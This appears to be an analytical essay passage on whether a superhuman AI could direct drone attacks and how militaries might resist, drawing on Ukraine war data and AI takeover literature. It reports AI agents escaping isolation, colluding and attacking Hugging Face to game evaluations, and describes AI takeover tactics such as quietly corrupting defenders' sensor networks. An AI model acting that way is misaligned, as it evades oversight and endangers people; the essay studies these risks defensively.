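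More kinds of data or a good model of how the defense works would reduce these numbers. But the defenders keep moving, so what the planner learned from last week's raid may no longer be true.

### Flying without pilots

AI pilots would remove the limit that the number of human pilots puts on a raid. If Russia used a human pilot for each drone in a raid of 948, with each flight lasting three hours, it would need about 360 pilots on eight-hour shifts to spread the flights over a day, or 948 to have all the drones in the air at once. Most of October's propeller-driven drones flew without pilots anyway, so the gain would come mainly from drones with cameras and a link, which could turn toward a target or away from an interceptor.

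Racing provides the clearest evidence that software can fly as well as the best people. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the newest results, from races in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The drones flew with one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and did their computing on board. *SkyDreamer* (2025) states that autonomous drones have beaten human world champions. The first system to beat champion-level pilots head to head was Swift, in 2022, which had more equipment to work with.

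A race is much more orderly than a war. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that the Abu Dhabi drones could exceed 100 km/h but flew through identical gates in an area of 95 by 28 meters. They did not have to find a camouflaged target in fog, and nobody was shooting at them. *On Your Own* (2025) still listed coordinating several autonomous racers as an open research question. The results are therefore good evidence about how well AI can handle a drone, but weak evidence about whether it could direct hundreds. They also apply more to FPV drones, which depend on scarce, skilled pilots, than to the long-range drones in the October count.

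### Coordination among 700 AI agents

The most striking recent case of large-scale AI coordination took place entirely in software. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

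OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, around 10% of all those on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others. A human staff would find it hard to organize so many strangers in a few days. But some of these figures are estimates, and the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents of their own. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) quotes the investigators admitting that these assistants had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

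The agents that attacked Hugging Face also wasted a lot of effort. They worked out within hours how to generate the answers their test required, then spent days trying to get around a second check that OpenAI had apparently never put in place. A superhuman planner would by definition have better judgment, so the incident is evidence only for the coordination part of superhuman direction.

Drones would also be harder to coordinate than software agents. The agents shared a message board that kept working, and they lost little when an experiment failed. Over Ukraine, jamming may cut a drone's link, and lost drones can't be recovered. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, suggests that the US military use AI in ways that build on "mission command", which gives subordinates a goal and leaves the method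 to them. Where links are unreliable, an AI directing drones would similarly have to load a good plan before takeoff and leave the rest to onboard software.

### Deception

Burdette and colleagues also recommend deception. Human planners already use it, but an AI could work out where each decoy would weaken the defenses most and vary the pattern every night.

About a third of Ukraine's successful interceptions in October 2026 may have been of decoys, if the 2,284 drones it stopped beyond the Shahed-types were all decoys. Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said Russia had launched more than 4,000 jet drones and 4,700 other drones, according to 24 Канал. Subtracting the 6,473 Shahed-types leaves at least about 2,200 decoys, roughly as many as Ukraine stopped, so crews apparently went after nearly all of them. That leaves little room to make defenders waste more effort on the same number of decoys,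 although better timing could make the waste more harmful.

A propeller-driven decoy also cannot imitate a jet, because radar shows its speed. Jets made up about 85% of October's leakage, so better use of decoys would mainly help the slower drones, which contributed much less. Decoys would help jets only if they drew away the fighters and crews that stop them. An AI might gain far more by corrupting the defenders' shared air picture, but it would first have to succeed in a separate cyberattack.

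### Faster design

Better engineering could hardly change the drones within a month. It could over a longer period, but increasing production would still take time. The jet-powered Geran-4, for example, took about six months to go from series production to mass use. Khmara said that Russia was launching fewer than 300 jet drones a month at the start of 2026. Even if an AI had finished the design instantly, Russia would still have needed most of the months between the first production drones and thousands of launches.

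Harasym and colleagues report in *A war of drones* that Russia added drone assembly buildings in Tatarstan throughout the year. But according to Welsch, engine shortages still slowed production. An AI might design an engine that is easier to make, but suppliers would still have to produce the parts.

Unlike hardware, new software doesn't have to be manufactured. The U.S. Air Force said that one change to an algorithm in DASH-2 would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If navigation or guidance software has room for similar gains, an AI could add them to drones already in storage, and the defender's adaptation lag would begin before it had seen any new hardware.

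### Does hardware leave much for planning to do?

One view is that once both sides have their weapons, planning explains only a small part of the result. Ukraine's experience in 2026 fits this view well. Interceptor drones gave it an advantage in the spring, but jets eroded much of that advantage starting in June, as Harasym and colleagues describe. Welsch attributes July's fall in the interception rate mainly to faster drones. October's figures for the Banderol also fit this view. Russia launched almost 360, and Ukraine stopped 143, or about 40%, compared with 75% of Shahed-type drones.

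Numbers can matter even more than quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a calculation in the RAND report in which 950 cheap drones beat 300 autonomous fighters that are each far more lethal. The figures fit Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of its weapons times the square of their number. If each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones' is 950² = 902,500. With fewer than 900 drones, the cheaper side would lose. The law describes forces that shoot at each other, which one-way attack drones do not, so it doesn't apply directly to October. But it illustrates why a planner with a fixed stock of drones lacks the most powerful way to improve its position, which is to add more of them.

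Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was skeptical of AI's military effects, arguing that a military revolution requires new technology, new weapon systems, new ways of operating and changes in organization. A superhuman planner could devise new ways of operating but could not produce the weapon systems by itself.

The opposing view is that human staffs leave large gains unused. If people in DASH-3 produced viable plans only 48% of the time, a better planner could improve results without any new hardware. Ukraine's interception rate also varies a lot between raids. NV's *Ukraine intercepts record 82% of Russian jet drones in latest attacks* (2026) cites an expert who put the rate for jet drones at more than 82% on October 7. The average for the month was 66%, so other raids must have gone much better for Russia, and a planner that knew why could repeat them.

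The two views differ mainly over how good human planning already is. In Allen's simulation, most of the improvement over a crude method came from assigning targets sensibly, and the most sophisticated method added only about two percentage points. If Russian staffs already assign targets sensibly, superhuman direction of October's drones might add a few hundred to the 1,614. If they don't, the gain might be about 900, judging by the October 2025 increase, and perhaps more if Ukraine recovered more slowly than it did then.

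Raids vary partly because of weather, distance and luck, which a planner can't fully control, so the variation is weaker evidence for large gains than it looks. An increase in leakage of about half is therefore better supported than a doubling. The evidence doesn't set a similar limit on the gains from choosing better targets, which could increase the damage even if no more drones got through.

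## Whether human militaries could blunt such an attack

If superhuman planning got half as many drones again past Ukraine's defenses, about 2,400 would have got through in October 2026 instead of 1,614. That would do severe harm, but Ukraine's army and essential services would probably keep working. The pessimistic argument therefore includes more than good planning. It has five premises:

1. The AI commands a large stock of drones.
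2. Its direction raises leakage beyond what the defenders can absorb.
3. It adapts faster than they do.
4. They cannot destroy its factories, launch sites, communications, power supply or computers.
5. Their own sensors and weapons may not stay under their control.

An AI with enough drones could defeat a country within days if a large enough share of them got past its defenses. Faster adaptation and surviving factories matter mainly if the attack lasts for months. If the AI also controlled the defenders' own weapons, that could make up for a weakness anywhere else in the argument that the attack would succeed. It is best to assume the AI has the drones, because how it would acquire them and why it would attack are separate questions.

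### Karnofsky, *AI 2027* and the critics

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it, because there would be so many of them. He set aside the question of why they might do so. On his assumptions, the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and set up an "AI headquarters" with servers and factories that people officially owned. From there they could build weapons or take over other people's.

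These copies would be equivalent to staff officers, engineers and hackers, but they would still need someone to build the drones before they could launch them. Karnofsky covers the step from computers to military force mostly in an appendix that he calls "necessarily speculative". His essay therefore supports the AI's advantage in planning and cyberattack better than its ability to equip an army.

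In the pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the United States and China let AI systems build a huge robot economy because each is afraid of falling behind the other. The AIs then kill most people with biological weapons and use drones only to hunt down survivors, so a good drone defense would not prevent most of the deaths.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that *AI 2027* lets the leading AI become far more powerful while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", expect organizations to remain slow to adopt it for tasks where mistakes have grave consequences. Running weapons factories without human supervision would surely be one. But they are predicting how typical organizations will behave, and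 a single reckless government might be enough to give an AI a large stock of drones.

### Scharre and Russell on small killer drones

An older dispute deals more directly with defense. In 2017 campaigners against autonomous weapons released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones recognize and kill people. Paul Scharre, who had helped write US policy on autonomous weapons, responded in the magazine IEEE Spectrum with an article that called the film "very much science fiction" and was excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2017).

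Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions Scharre found in the film:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defense against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

He rated these somewhere between questionable and "completely fanciful". He wrote that "every military technology has a countermeasure" and that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the drones in the film.

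The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who appears in the film, and several co-authors replied in 2018. They argued, as quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), that autonomous weapons need no individual supervision, so a few people can launch "essentially unlimited numbers". They pointed out that small lethal drones such as the American Switchblade were already in mass production, and doubted that anyone could quickly build defenses over wide areas.

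The war in Ukraine has partly supported both sides. Scharre was right that countermeasures would appear, and the nets over Ukrainian roads resemble his chicken wire. But nets do little against a Shahed, and Ukraine has put them up much more slowly than it planned. Russell and his co-authors were right to worry about coverage, but "essentially unlimited" is too strong because autonomy removes the need for pilots but not for factories, explosives or launch sites. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since countermeasures can exist without there being enough of them in the right places when the attack comes.

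Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, sides with Russell. He thinks nets, microwave weapons and interceptors can work locally but will be hard to extend across whole cities. Defenders also have to install them in advance, which gives an attacker time to study and plan around them. He is mainly concerned about attacks on civilians. He considers military targets harder for autonomous drones because of camouflage, decoys, prepared defenses and the need to spare friendly troops.

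A commenter on the forum post *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* replied that the arms race would be more even than in the post's scenario. Each shipment of drones would cost the attackers millions of dollars, and a state that found a shipment would tighten its borders and bomb the senders. The commenter also wants directed-energy weapons along coasts and borders near large cities. These arguments are more convincing for an attack by terrorists than for one by an AI, which might have no known territory to bomb. Current lasers also have a short range, so covering a long border with them would be very expensive.

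### How the size of the stock changes the answer

Suppose a country the size of Ukraine can make 1,000 engagements a day, slightly more than the 948 drones Russia launched in its largest attack up to the end of May 2026. Under ordinary planning, each engagement succeeds 75% of the time, as in October. Superhuman planning raises the share that gets through by half, from 25% to 37.5%, so the success rate falls to 62.5%. The table shows how many drones would get through if the AI used its whole stock within 30 days or in a single day.

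| Stock | 30 days, ordinary planning | 30 days, superhuman planning | One day, ordinary planning | One day, superhuman planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 375 | 250 | 375 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 3,750 | 9,250 | 9,375 |
| 100,000 | 77,500 | 81,250 | 99,250 | 99,375 |

Superhuman planning makes the most difference when the attacker has few drones. With 100,000 drones in a month, it increases the number that get through by less than 5%, because the defense never engages most of them. A mediocre human staff could saturate the same defense. With 1,000 drones, it increases the number that get through by half, but those 125 extra drones would have to hit exceptionally important targets to stop a country from functioning.

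The middle row is the hardest to judge. Ten thousand drones in a month is a third more than Russia launched in May 2026, when Ukraine's armed forces and essential services kept working. A defense with Ukraine's experience could probably blunt that attack. Launching all 10,000 in one day would be more than ten times Russia's largest raid. No country has faced a raid that size, and the AI would need far more launch sites than Russia uses, and far more crews or automatic launchers, all ready at the same time.

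The limit of 1,000 engagements is a guess, since no published Russian attack has shown Ukraine's national limit. A richer country might manage several thousand, which could be enough to engage 100,000 drones spread evenly over a month, or about 3,300 a day. But at a success rate of 62.5%, about 37,500 would still get through, and if all 100,000 came in one day, most would not be engaged at all. Against a stock that large, the outcome depends mostly on destroying drones before launch and protecting their targets.

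### Whether the AI would adapt faster

Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, describes drone warfare as a "call-and-response innovation cycle" in which either offense or defense can lead. Azerbaijan's drones gave it a major advantage over Armenia in 2020 because Armenia had few defenses against them.

A simple model can show what "faster" would have to mean. Suppose the attacker introduces an important new measure every *a* months, and the defender needs *d* months to answer each one. The share of the war in which the attacker has an unanswered measure is

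min(1, *d* / *a*).

Ukraine was stopping three-quarters of jet-powered Shaheds about four months after their mass use began. If an attacker introduced a change that important once a year, a defender that took four months to respond would be exposed for a third of the time. If the changes came every four months, the defender would always be exposed, and cutting its response time to two months would reduce that to half the time.

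An AI could change its drones' software every few days, but it could change their hardware only as fast as factories could retool. An army that put every update of its own through a peacetime procurement process would fall far behind on software. Concrete shelters and dispersal would still keep much of their value, because new software wouldn't make a drone faster or let it carry more explosive.

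Buterin objects that defenders could use AI too. Ukraine already has interceptors whose software can fly the attack after a person picks the target. AI could also help allocate crews, merge sensor tracks and design new interceptors. But defenders might not get an equally capable system. If only the attacker has superhuman AI, the attacker could plausibly adapt faster in software, but less plausibly in weapons that take months to build. Karnofsky also raises the possibility that the defenders' AIs would coordinate with the attacker.

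### Destroying the source

The most detailed study of how governments might stop such an attacker is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research organization RAND. It examines three emergency measures against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. Vermeer chose measures that the United States might be able to take quickly, on its own and with global reach.

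The first measure is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 detonations to produce a strong enough pulse over a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a metal-sided building without windows can reduce it tenfold. The detonations could also ruin the power and communications that people need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike.

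Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but the shutdown would probably be incomplete. More than 1,500 exchange points connect the internet's networks, and over 600 undersea cables are in service or planned. Even if governments disabled many of these, private links and satellites would remain, and a capable AI might find other routes. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, so people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

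Vermeer thinks specialized AI programs are more promising, though highly speculative. One kind would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while another would hunt down the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter could be too weak to win if humans controlled it tightly, but could go rogue itself if they gave it more freedom. The defenders' program might still have an advantage, because it could use whole data centers openly while the rogue AI had to steal processing power.

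These findings support pessimism about removing a hidden AI from the world's computers, but they are less relevant to stopping its drones. Vermeer left out local measures such as cutting power to a data center, which he thinks would probably be better where the targets are known. He also thinks planning with other governments before a crisis could make more options available. He excluded strikes on power plants or computers because they would be hard to carry out worldwide, but a drone campaign depends on particular factories, launch sites and stores of explosives. An army could blunt the attack by destroying those, even if copies of the AI survived elsewhere.

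Karnofsky expects the AI to protect its headquarters by hiding it behind human owners, dividing it among several sites or placing it underground. The AI could also become dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack. This is easier to imagine for servers than for a drone industry. At 200 kg each, 1,000 Shahed-type drones a day would weigh 200 tonnes, not counting fuel, packaging and waste. Suppliers, power lines and truck traffic would give investigators a lot to find. They might still overlook the factory if it appeared to belong to an ordinary arms company working for a government.

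Recent wars show that attacks on drone units and their suppliers can help without ending a drone campaign. American and Israeli strikes on Iranian drone units may have contributed to the fall in launches, although Iran had other reasons to slow down. Ukrainian attacks stopped production at Russia's only optical fiber plant, but Russia then bought its fiber from China. An AI with outside suppliers might recover in the same way until those suppliers learned who their customer was or their governments stopped them.

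### Keeping control of sensors and weapons

RAND also tested how officials might respond if an AI took over systems they relied on. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers and first had to respond to a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. In the scenario, AI controlled robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies.

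Participants in the exercise wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. Many thought that existing capabilities would be inadequate and that the AI might already have spread too far for an effective response. They asked for secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. These experienced people found important gaps in their plans when they assumed an AI takeover, but the exercise cannot show how likely such a takeover is, because its designers decided in advance how far the AI had spread.

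Drone attacks would make part of the attribution problem easier, because radar tracks and wreckage can help investigators find where the drones came from and who built them. But this evidence may not reveal who gave the order if the drones came from a hijacked national arsenal. A government could then retaliate against a country that had lost control of its weapons.

Opinions differ on whether defenders could secure their networks against a superhuman attacker. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an optimistic RAND paper on designing practical safeguards for critical and digital infrastructure. If such safeguards worked, they would also help against a superhuman AI directed by a hostile state or company. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, another forum post, recommends kill switches and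 secure communications, and warns that a rogue AI could use existing surveillance networks against people.

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are evidence that AI can attack real organizations at scale. A company connected to the internet is an easier target than a well-isolated air defense network, but many military drones use commercial parts and software, so they may share some of the company's weak points.

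### A surprise attack from a limited stock

If an AI had a few thousand drones, no way to replace them, and one chance to attack before governments knew it was hostile, the number of drones that got past defenses in the first hours would decide the outcome. That number would depend heavily on what the defenders had prepared. The AI would have little time to adapt, and destroying its factories afterward would not undo the damage.

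In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used 117 small drones to destroy about 10 Russian aircraft, by the US estimate, at bases that had relied on distance for protection. *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, warns that fences and guard posts can no longer secure an air base against cheap drones. At the same rate, 1,000 drones would destroy about 85 parked aircraft if the defenders were equally unprepared. A large air force could survive that loss, but losing as many tankers and early-warning aircraft would be much more serious.

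Prepared defenders can do much better on the first day. The United Arab Emirates, which had modern defenses and good reason to expect retaliation, stopped 93% of the drones that it detected on the first day of the 2026 Iran war. Lithuania, by contrast, learned of a single drone from eyewitnesses in July 2025.

Evidence from human wars applies fairly well here because the drones and defenses would be much the same. The main difference is that an AI might attack many countries at once. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, fighters from several countries helped shoot down the drones. That help might not come if every ally were under attack. But spreading the drones out would also weaken the attack on each country. Ten thousand drones split among 20 countries would be 500 each, about half as many as in Russia's largest raid on Ukraine.

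Shelters, dispersed aircraft, spare electrical equipment and trained crews would be useful even before anyone knew who the attacker was. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend that the United States concentrate on resilience and on countering fast-changing military uses of AI, whoever leads the race to build more advanced systems. They have hostile states in mind, but many of the same preparations would help against a rogue AI.

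### A long war against an AI with factories

If the AI can replace its drones, the outcome depends mainly on whether people can destroy or cut off its industry. Adapting to new drone designs also matters, but a steadily growing supply of ordinary drones could eventually defeat a defense that had countered every new design.

At 1,500 deliveries a day and a success rate of 24% per launch, Ukraine's interceptor drones could stop about 360 drones a day if crews launched every interceptor. Russia launched an average of 209 Shahed-type drones a day in October 2026. An AI that produced 1,000 a day, nearly five times as many, would leave at least 640 a day for guns, aircraft and jammers to deal with.

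The defenders could also expand production. But even if they kept the same ratio of interceptors to drones, more drones would get through as the attack grew, unless the defenders achieved the full coverage of every point that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. That would be very hard across a whole country. Repairs would also have to keep pace with the damage, and Ukraine's did not in the winter of 2025–26.

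The AI would need its own supply of engines, electronics, fuel and explosives, and a way to repair the machines that make them. In an undated interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Scharre said that robots building other robots and launching them on their own were not a near-term prospect. Until an AI can handle all of this production itself, people can refuse to work for it, stop supplying it or attack its few fully automated plants. Vermeer's worst case assumes that the AI can already survive without human maintainers, so people could not put pressure on it by withholding maintenance.

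Evidence from human wars is useful for estimating production, repair and the effects of bombing factories, but much less useful for predicting how a war with an AI would end. Governments at war respond to casualties, public opinion and offers of peace. An AI might care about none of these, or it might bargain if its factories or computers were at risk. Past wars provide no evidence about which is more likely.

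### An attack through compromised networks

Defenders are worst off if the AI can corrupt their sensors or take over their weapons. Control of those systems then decides the result, because the attacker also gains any weapons it takes over. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. If an AI took over even 5% of one month's supply, it would gain 10,000 drones without building any, most of them already close to the defenders.

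Losing only the warning network would also weaken the defense considerably. In the earlier example of a belt of 500 mobile fire groups, each group has a 20% chance of shooting down a drone that comes within its reach. With five minutes' warning, the groups can move, so a drone crossing the belt can meet about seven of them, and they stop about 75% of the drones. Without the warning, a drone meets two groups on average, and they stop about 33%, so the share getting through rises from 25% to 67% even though the AI's drones are no better. The example assumes that drones arrive slowly enough for every group to reach its position and fire.

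Separate systems would limit the damage if they fail independently. Suppose a country has three warning networks, and the AI has a 30% chance of compromising each. If those chances are independent, the AI has a less than 3% chance of compromising all three. If the networks share a software flaw, that chance could be as high as 30%. Buying three products from different companies may therefore add little protection when all three use the same components or receive updates through the same service.

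Human wars offer only limited evidence about this case. In February 2026, a Starlink shutdown aimed at Russian forces left parts of Ukraine's front unable to intercept drones. During the 2026 Iran war, friendly fire brought down three American fighters over Kuwait. These were accidents or side effects, and people soon noticed them. An AI could corrupt a network more quietly, perhaps by hiding a few tracks each night, and wait until the defenders trusted it completely.

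Older and simpler defenses would become more important. A Gepard can find and shoot a drone with its own radar, a soldier can fire a shotgun without a network, and a concrete wall has no software to hack. Human crews could also keep the power to disconnect a weapon that behaves strangely. But if they disconnected everything, the mobile fire groups in the example would lose their shared warning network and again stop only a third of the drones, just as if the AI had disabled the network.
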